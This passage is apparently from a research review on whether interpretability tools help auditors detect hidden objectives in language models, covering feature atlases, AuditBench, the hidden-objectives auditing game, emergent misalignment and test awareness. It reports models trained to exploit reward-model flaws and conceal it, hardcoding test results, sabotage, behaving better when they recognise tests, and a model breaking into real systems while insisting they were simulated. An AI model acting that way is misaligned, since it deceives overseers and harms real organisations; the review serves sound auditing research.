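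$$r_\star(x) = h_\star(x) - D_\star z(x), \qquad \hat{r}_\star(x) = D_\star^B \, z_\star^B(x)$$

The auditor reads the first dictionary to see what the target shares with the panel, and the second to see what may be unique to the target.

The code $z$ depends only on the panel's activations, even when an auditor is examining the target. If a secret password triggers something in the target but does nothing special in the panel models, the whole effect goes into the residual. Conversely, if the panel models activate a feature on some prompt and the target doesn't, the decoder still adds that feature's usual contribution, and the residual has to cancel it. The auditor also has to run all four panel models on every prompt.

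Feature strengths also need care, because a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model barely represents a concept. An entry covering phishing, secret tracking and the spreading of rumours has a strength of 0.74 in OLMo-2, 0.59 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Qwen also scores 0.14 on an entry about robots and machines, and 0.12 and 0.15 on the other two published examples from that atlas. Its low figure for the phishing entry is therefore probably a general property of its decoder and has little to do with phishing.

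### How well new models fit

To test attachment, Wu and Che trained two atlases on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, leaving Mistral out of one and Qwen2.5 out of the other. They then tested each atlas on the model it had left out, replacing that model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measuring how much its next-token predictions changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

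| Model | FVU | KL divergence | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 0.31–0.53 | 0.17–0.44 | 0.02–0.15 |
| Mistral, left out | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, left out | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

The atlas describes Qwen poorly and Mistral better, though still incompletely. An FVU of 0.73 means that it accounts for only 27 per cent of the variation in Qwen's activations. When Qwen ran on the reconstruction, its prediction error rose by 1.04, which means that the probability it gave the correct next token fell to about 35 per cent of its former value, taking the geometric mean. For Mistral the figure is about 76 per cent.

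When Qwen was a panel member, its FVU was 0.53 and its KL divergence 0.18, so Wu and Che attribute its poorer fit as a target to things in Qwen that the other models lack. The fit could also be worse because a panel member's activations help determine the code, while a target's do not. The target may have the same features as the panel but use them at different strengths or times.

Ognev and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. They trained dictionaries on models with about a billion parameters, then kept the dictionaries fixed and attached new models. When they attached Gemma 3 to a dictionary trained on three other models, using only a decoder as Wu and Che do, the reconstruction explained 79.5 per cent as much variance as a dictionary trained for Gemma. When they also gave Gemma its own encoder, the figure rose to 98.4 per cent, with the same shared features. For Qwen3.5, which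 they attached to a dictionary trained on four models, it rose from 88.1 to 97.2 per cent. The shared dictionary could therefore represent much of what the decoder alone had missed. Wu and Che's models are larger, so the size of the effect may differ, but their residual probably contains some features that their dictionary covers as well as some that it doesn't, so calling all of it "panel-uncovered" is too strong.

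### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the residual dictionary on hidden objectives they had planted. They trained small add-ons to Mistral and Qwen that made the models promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's epicycles, or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each objective, they fitted a decoder on neutral text and generated one set of transcripts that showed the objective and one that didn't. They then trained a residual dictionary of 4,096 features on those transcripts and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the set that showed it.

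The top-ranked feature matched the planted objective in all six runs, with three random seeds for each model. Wu and Che also trained two baselines on Mistral, but not on Qwen. The best matching feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a two-model crosscoder. They also subtracted the directions of the top six residual features while the models wrote their answers, and the share of answers that expressed the objective fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

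This is a weaker test of auditing than it seems, because the ranking requires transcripts that already show the objective. Anyone who had them could have read the words "Lunaria Mousse" there. The experiment shows that the method can locate the internal counterpart of a behaviour that someone has already elicited, but not that an auditor would find an objective without knowing which prompts reveal it.

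The comparison with the baselines isn't quite even either. The residual dictionary was trained on the audit transcripts, which in the Lunaria case on Mistral gave about 17,000 token positions, more than half of them from answers that promoted the brand. The baselines had dictionaries of the same size but trained on 400 million tokens, so presumably most of their features covered other subjects. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the same transcripts would have shown how much of the advantage came from the atlas. The baselines' top features also separated the two sets of transcripts about as well. They were typically 9.7 and 10.7 times more active when the objective was present, compared with 8.5 times for the atlas method. An auditor can also read a list of 12 features in a few minutes. The atlas method's clearer advantage is that it needs little data for each new model, since attaching Mistral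 took about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts once the atlas existed.

The suppression result shows that the directions can stop the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other effects. The rate was still 0.59 at a strength of −14 and fell to 0.05 at −15. Such a sudden drop could mean the intervention was disrupting the answers more generally. Wu and Che say that it can make answers generic and that they treat it as a diagnosis, not a fix. Their control answers stayed free of the objective, but these were already free of it before the intervention, so they provide little evidence about side effects.

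In this experiment, the decoder for Mistral reached an FVU of 0.117 on neutral text, far better than the 0.59 in the main test. This is hard to reconcile with the attachment results, since both tests used linear decoders for nearly the same model.

The planted objectives also suited the method unusually well, since no panel model had an objective like promoting a nonexistent dessert. A real hidden objective could consist of ordinary concepts that every panel model represents, such as pleasing the user or avoiding correction. The shared dictionary might then absorb it and leave little in the residual. Wu and Che acknowledge a related limit, which is that the method treats anything all the panel models share as normal. If all four flattered their users, flattery in a fifth model would not stand out. The residual shows how a model differs from the panel, but not whether anything is wrong with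 it.

### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also examined a tendency that nobody had planted. They compared 96 of Qwen's transcripts on political subjects with 96 on neutral institutional subjects and looked for residual features more active in the first group. They found a cluster of features related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and placing law and order above individual rights.

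They then subtracted the cluster's direction while Qwen answered two sets of political prompts. Refusals fell from 100% to 64% of answers in one set, and answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42% in the other. The subtraction had essentially no effect on answers to a hundred prompts on subjects such as mathematics and cooking.

This is reasonable evidence that the cluster influences how Qwen handles these prompts. But Qwen always showed the behaviour on these curated prompts, so any effective disturbance could only lower the rates. Subtracting a random direction of equal size would have shown how much of the fall was specific to the cluster. Each set had only 20 prompts, with 50 answers to each, and an automatic rule scored the results.

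The finding also depends on which models were in the panel. Wu and Che describe all four as Western-trained, and say that the shared dictionary might have included the same features if the panel had contained models closer to Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a different method and found political features in a later Qwen model, which makes it more likely that the difference is real, but neither result shows whether anyone intended it.

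### Do shared features mean the same thing?

All of these methods assume some degree of universality. We now have much more evidence for universality in language models than Olah and colleagues had for image networks in 2020, but the evidence is stronger for shared meanings than for shared effects.

Puri and colleagues did not train a joint dictionary at all. They took an existing labelled dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and looked for a rotation $T$ that lines up its activations $A_c$ with those of another model, $A_s$:

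$$\min_T \; \|A_s - A_c T^{\top}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^{\top} = I$$

A simple rotation let researchers describe a concept using Gemma's labels and look for it in Llama, Qwen or GPT-2. Ranking passages by a translated feature gave an average precision of 0.36 to 0.49, where 1 would be perfect and chance was 0.046. So the rotation carries over a good deal of meaning but also loses a good deal.

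*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates each model's activations into a common space and trains a single dictionary there. The dictionary's FVU was 0.132 to 0.145 on the four models used in training and 0.106 on a fifth, OLMo. These figures measure only how well the dictionary rebuilds the translated activations, not what the translation lost, although they look far better than Wu and Che's. For a typical feature among the 590 compared, the sets of inputs that activated it most in different models overlapped by 0.57, where 1 means identical sets.

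Ognev and colleagues ran the most detailed checks. Their four models share a dictionary of 32,768 features, but each has its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as four separate dictionaries. Of each model's 128 strongest features for the same token, about 59 were common to all four. Training encouraged this overlap by requiring each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. But in a smaller version of the experiment, removing that requirement lowered the typical correlation between models only from 0.87 to 0.70.

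Most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model no longer did in a larger sample. In 20,000 tokens, there were 1,397 features that only one model appeared to use regularly. In 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still seemed exclusive, while 497 were shared and nearly all the rest had become too rare to classify. Auditors most want to find exclusive features, and a short sample can make hundreds of shared features look exclusive.

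Labels that were clear in at least one model carried over well to the others. Only 17 per cent of the sampled labels met that standard, but their clarity averaged 0.85 out of 1 across all four models. Their faithfulness, which here measures whether changing the feature changes the behaviour that the label describes, averaged only 0.21. A feature's clarity in one model correlated strongly with its clarity in another (0.93), but the correlation for faithfulness was much weaker (0.37). An auditor who reads in an atlas that a feature detects requests for weapons can therefore tentatively reuse that label on a new model, but would need to test again any claim that the feature causes refusals.

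Some effects do carry over. Wu and Che found features in their atlases that distinguish refusing from complying. They translated ten of these features through each target model's decoder and added them to that model's activations. Mistral then refused 58 per cent of 100 harmful requests, up from 28 per cent, and Qwen refused 98 per cent, up from 74 per cent. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

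### Do circuits carry over?

Two models can represent a problem in similar ways and still solve it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. Their representations were most alike on the problems where reasoning failed, and the similarity collapsed once the models began to generate their answers. The models also had information in common that they did not use to reach those answers. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input generalise across architectures, while findings about reasoning circuits do not. If that is right, an atlas of features could serve many models, but an atlas of circuits would need much more work for each model.

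Within a family of models the prospects are better. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They gave every attention head and feed-forward block in the small model a score for its importance to a task, and learned a matrix $W$ that converts those scores into scores for the large model:

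$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}} W$$

They adjusted $W$ until the large model, with its low-scoring parts disrupted, still gave nearly its normal output on a set of training tasks. Then they applied it to a task outside that set. When they used a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to predict circuits in one with 3 billion, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 over six tasks on a measure that combines faithfulness at different circuit sizes. Random circuits scored 0.25, and circuits found directly in the larger model scored 0.38.

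Direct analysis beat the prediction on two sets of science questions, scoring 0.52 and 0.48 against 0.47 and 0.38. On addition and subtraction, direct analysis did hardly better than chance (0.26 and 0.25), which lowered its average. Transfer was weaker between models that differed more in size, and much weaker in the Qwen2.5 family.

Only a ranking of heads and blocks transfers here, and it doesn't show what each one computes or how they connect. Shao and colleagues also cite earlier work that found similar algorithms in models of different sizes, but in different components. An auditor could use the predicted ranking to decide where to start looking in a larger model, but would still have to trace and test the circuit there.

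## Do internal maps help auditors find planted problems?

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody can check whether the auditor missed a problem, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. Researchers therefore make test models, which they call "model organisms" after the animals biologists study in laboratories. They train a specific fault into a model, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and check their answers against the fault they planted. Comparing the auditors' success with and without a particular tool shows how much the tool helped.

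### The 2025 auditing game

Chatbots often learn from a reward model, a second AI system that scores responses by imitating human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit those mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. They invented 52 mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on artificial documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the high scores they were supposed to earn, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained the model never to admit that it had this objective.

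Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Wu and Che tested their reference atlas on an easier task, which started from transcripts that already showed the planted objective. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without the data. The key step for the successful teams was finding the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the list there, or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

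The best team, with only one researcher working, took 90 minutes and used features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature was most active on training passages about reward models' mistakes, which led the team to the rest.

Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first because the features seemed to have exposed knowledge that the model was hiding. They then used the same sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. This search found the incriminating documents just as well. The sentence and the documents are both about unwanted AI behaviour, so a search engine can match them without access to the model.

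The features had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from the behaviour. If an auditor has noticed only that the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for the recipe turns up other recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model mistakes were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is the game's best evidence for looking inside the model, although the researchers already knew the answer.

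The model's outputs also contained clues. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors began its answer with a supposed private note about what to leave out, it sometimes added that it should avoid mentioning reward models. When made to write both sides of a conversation, it asked probing questions as the user, a role its training in secrecy had not covered. A team with the training data could have used such clues to choose what to search for. The game therefore shows that SAE features can lead to the answer, but not that the winning teams needed them. Anthropic concluded that the work didn't establish whether interpretability helps in practice.

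### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces them with AI agents that can start afresh as often as needed. One agent, which could chat with the model from the 2025 game, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, won 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. They report that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. They had used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rate might be lower on a new one.

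A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model from the 2025 game, but researchers can't learn which tools work in general from one model with one objective.

### AuditBench

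Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 models to answer that question. They trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half the models learned the behaviour from artificial documents that described it, and half from sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it discreet answers to imitate or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Before this step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. After the stricter training, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

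The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. For each, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent received all the target's responses at once. The agent succeeded most often, in 58.0 per cent of runs, when the target continued raw text outside the chat format. It succeeded in 53.2 per cent when the target wrote messages as if it were the user, and in 51.6 per cent when the target continued answers whose first words the second model had written.

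The five internal tools were SAE features, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words. The average effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
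|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | With penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | With penalties | −3.8 points |

These averages include steering for honesty, which did particularly badly. It made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads, so its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering each helped with eight of the 14 behaviours. SAE features gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

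Internal maps did help in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

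### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the agent, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this feature but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested whether the model cheated.

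Agents also underused a black-box tool. They could ask the target model to continue raw text, but in two-thirds of their runs they didn't. The same technique became the most successful tool when a second model wrote the prompts in bulk. A tool that reads the model's internals might improve as much with better software around it, or with a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5.

AuditBench also tested a limited use of a feature catalogue. The SAE tool gave the agent a filtered list of features from 50 standard prompts. Anthropic's researchers had traced the chocolate to its cause by checking which features were active during a suspicious answer, but the agent couldn't do this. The tool's dictionary, which Goodfire had published for the ordinary Llama model, may also have had no feature for something the fine-tuning added. The poor result is good evidence against handing an agent a long list of features,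 but weaker evidence against letting an auditor query an atlas during an investigation.

### Features against simple probes

Unlike AuditBench's agent, an auditor who knows what to look for can train a probe to detect it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAE features at detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They then tested the classifiers on prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected SAE features to do better on these prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

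Instead, a simple linear probe on the activations generalized better than the SAE features. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

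Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost some of the information that identifies harmful intent.

They suspect a mixture of three possible explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many concepts, and the SAE is working as intended but doesn't help with this task. Alternatively, the concept may be a simple combination of a few others that the dictionary learned badly or missed. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so limiting a classifier to a few features doesn't steer it towards the right ones. This result and similar findings elsewhere led them to give SAE research a lower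 priority.

The features were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably improved the probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported similar results from simpler methods of finding accidental patterns.

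These experiments strongly support using probes to monitor known dangers. They are weaker evidence about audits, because nobody can collect labelled examples of an objective they haven't thought of. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour, and gave the 2025 auditing game as an example.

### Feature lists and traced circuits compared

The results above all concern features, probes or other ways of reading and changing activations. AuditBench's tools did not include circuit tracing, and the winning team in the 2025 game looked up individual features without tracing the connections between them. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested feature lists and traced circuits separately on the same models.

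One study trained 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some copies could explain their rule correctly, some were not trained to explain it, and some gave a confident but false explanation. An agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the copy's other decisions.

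Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether internal tools add anything that an auditor could not learn by asking the model. They proved a limit on the possible gain. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

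The term $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the other three already reveal. If the explanation is complete and correct, this is zero and the tool can't help. The average accuracies, in per cent, fit that picture:

| Information given to the agent | No explanation training | False explanations | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
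| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Plus traced circuits | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Plus RelP | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |

The margins of error are about two points, so neither SAE features nor traced circuits reliably helped, but RelP did. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the neurons in their circuits, but here it estimated how much each piece of information in the prompt contributed to the decision. An auditor needs access to the model's internals to run RelP, but not a catalogue of features or a map of circuits.

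The scores also suggest why the feature lists failed. Whether a piece of information belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in the RelP scores, but at most about 2 per cent of the variation in the SAE-based scores. For example, the SAE features indicated that the prompt mentioned a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision.

Traced circuits should do better at this, since they are supposed to show which features influenced the output. Their failure is disappointing, but the test used only one small model and one published set of transcoders. The agent also had to interpret each circuit as text, and Zhong and colleagues say better ways of presenting circuits are worth trying. The test is still informative because the rules were simple and the relevant information was clearly labeled, and a real audit would offer neither advantage.

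### How realistic are planted problems?

Anthropic acknowledged that the 2025 game was unrealistic in one important way, because a small part of the training data fully explained what was wrong. A fault that arises in ordinary training may have no such source. The game's auditors and AuditBench's agent also knew there was something to find, so neither test measures how often an auditor would accuse a normal model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by including two benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

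Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to spot in a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. An auditor can find the word by reading which concepts are active just before the model answers and picking out any that the conversation hasn't mentioned. The causes of natural behaviour are often ordinary parts of the prompt, so they don't stand out in this way.

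To study natural behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd responses from models that nobody had altered to produce them, then edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had caused the error. The researchers then asked an agent to predict the effects of such edits, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read activations, including SAE features. None of the tools improved its predictions. Changing the agent's underlying model and running an automated overnight search for better instructions made no difference.

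The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. With a tool that describes activations in words, the causal link was explicit in the output for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain that link and that finding it may require tracing circuits. They did not test circuits, and they excluded steering and other interventions because these would have come close to running the experiment itself. An auditor can also edit the prompt in such cases, so the test is weaker evidence about behaviours whose causes nobody can isolate that way. Even so, the results suggest that a tool which finds planted quirks may not explain natural ones.

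The training that plants a behaviour can make it easier or harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared test models with the originals on thousands of unrelated web passages. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens and translated it into words. For some models trained on artificial documents, the words were related to the planted behaviour, so an auditor with both models could have guessed the subject without seeing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect a fault that emerged more gradually would be harder to detect because it would be spread more widely through the model.

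But fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method that taught them to prefer one answer over another. The retrained models kept more of their general ability, and where that ability improved most, the logit lens became better at recovering the hidden rule. In another set of 19 models, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage to the test models may therefore explain some of the failures of internal tools, though these correlations don't prove it.

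Sheshadri and colleagues found that success rates varied widely within AuditBench alone. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Since nobody knows which type a future frontier model will resemble, they recommend testing every auditing tool on many kinds of model.

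## What has looking inside added to audits of frontier models?

Developers also use tools that examine a model's internals to investigate behaviour that nobody planted. These cases have no known correct answer, so nobody can score the tools as Sheshadri and colleagues did with AuditBench. We can still ask what researchers learned from a model's activations that its transcripts had not already shown, and whether they needed a map made in advance to learn it.

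### Persona features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They generated 6,000 questions with wrong answers on each of several subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, although none of that advice was about robbing banks.

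They compared each copy with the original using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it beforehand on one middle layer, using ordinary text from GPT-4o's own training data. For each feature $j$, they calculated how much its average activation rose after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[z_j^{\text{after}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[z_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

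The averages cover 44 questions that tend to bring out the misbehaviour. The researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features with the largest increases and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Adding any of these ten made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, which makes it unlikely that the steering worked simply by breaking the model.

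They then looked at which texts activated the ten features. The most powerful one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature made it give false answers.

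The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned copy the researchers examined from every aligned one. This perfect separation is partly a result of selection, because they had used nine of the misaligned copies to rank the features. Their experiments with mixed training data are more informative. When 5 per cent of the data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but the copies still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misalignment appeared only when the bad share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

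A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a copy trained on honest solutions. Other tests then showed that the copy trained to cheat had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. So the feature revealed a problem that the standard test missed, though better-chosen behavioural tests would have revealed it too.

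The researchers needed a dictionary made in advance, which they could use on every copy, but its features didn't have to be labelled beforehand. They ranked the features by how much each had changed, tested them by steering, and interpreted only the few that remained. Soligo and colleagues got a similar result without a dictionary. They subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. The dictionary had the advantage of dividing the change into several directions that people could interpret separately. The OpenAI team also says it made faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler methods.

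Both approaches started from misbehaviour that somebody had already seen. To test how much this mattered, the OpenAI team repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who read those 100 descriptions and found several about villains and sarcasm would have good reason to investigate. But the steering step needs some way to measure misbehaviour, and the team doesn't know how well it would work without one. They also describe their case as relatively easy, because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was obvious. Longer training may change a model so much that the old dictionary no longer describes it well.

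### Silent suspicion of a test

Auditors hope that a model will behave the same way outside a test as it does in one. Many recent models recognise tests, but a transcript shows this only if the model writes it down. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's internal tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

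A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested may not affect its behaviour. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the suspicion and leave everything else alone. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggests that its good behaviour in those tests depended partly on recognising them as tests. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic could not have shown this as clearly, because it would also have changed the situation the model was responding to.

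These results need careful controls, such as steering with random directions of the same size. The representation may also cover more than its label suggests. If a model uses much the same direction for "this is a test" and "something about this request is suspicious", suppressing that direction will make the model less wary in general, and it may misbehave for that reason.

An auditor who already wants to know about test awareness can run this experiment without an atlas, by writing prompts that resemble tests and prompts that don't, then looking for a direction that distinguishes them. An atlas would be more useful for noticing that test awareness was worth investigating.

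### Did Mythos 5 believe its surroundings were simulated?

In 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. Either it believed this and was badly mistaken about the facts, or it didn't and knowingly risked harming real people.

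In July, Anthropic based its conclusion largely on the model's own statements. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew that conclusion and admitted that it had relied too heavily on those statements.

Most of the new evidence came from experiments that did not involve activations. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan. When they added signs that the network was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But it still went ahead with its plan in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before.

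The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. When researchers paused the transcript and asked about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they said the answer was a private note. So the model's statements about the simulation were an unreliable guide to how it weighed the evidence, and they had little influence on what it did.

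Anthropic used two internal tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. The first, the template lens or T-lens, gives each word $w$ a template, which is the average activation that comes before that word in a large body of text:

$$t_w = \mathbb{E}\big[h \mid \text{the next word is } w\big]$$

The method then measures how closely a new activation resembles each template. In sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered in the activations at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences, although the sentences themselves contained no such words.

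The second tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), generates a short description of an activation. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19 per cent) the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real. Here too, the surrounding text contained no doubts about the simulation.

This evidence agrees with the behavioural experiments but is weak on its own. The difference in the T-lens results is small. The 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often things are described as real in NLA output when a model is in an actual simulation. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a "real" checkout page had loaded, which could mean only that the page worked. Anthropic warns that NLA output can include made-up content, and calls the internal results inconclusive on their own.

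The researchers also used NLAs on the model's answers to their questions. In about 4 per cent (103 of 2,430) of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was rationalising. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have described the text. Such a description does little to help an auditor determine whether the model believed its own argument.

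An internal research model of similar ability had also broken into outside systems, after spending a long time trying to work out whether the internet was real. The NLAs found rationalisation at one point in its transcript, after it had established that its internet access was real, but neither tool otherwise found signs that it was hiding doubts in its reasoning. The tools therefore don't find concealed doubt in every model that makes this mistake, which gives the result for Mythos 5 a little more weight.

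The researchers then asked this second model whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLAs gave a consistent signal of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Because the signal was so rare, its absence from the answers where the model stopped is weak evidence unless there were many such answers.

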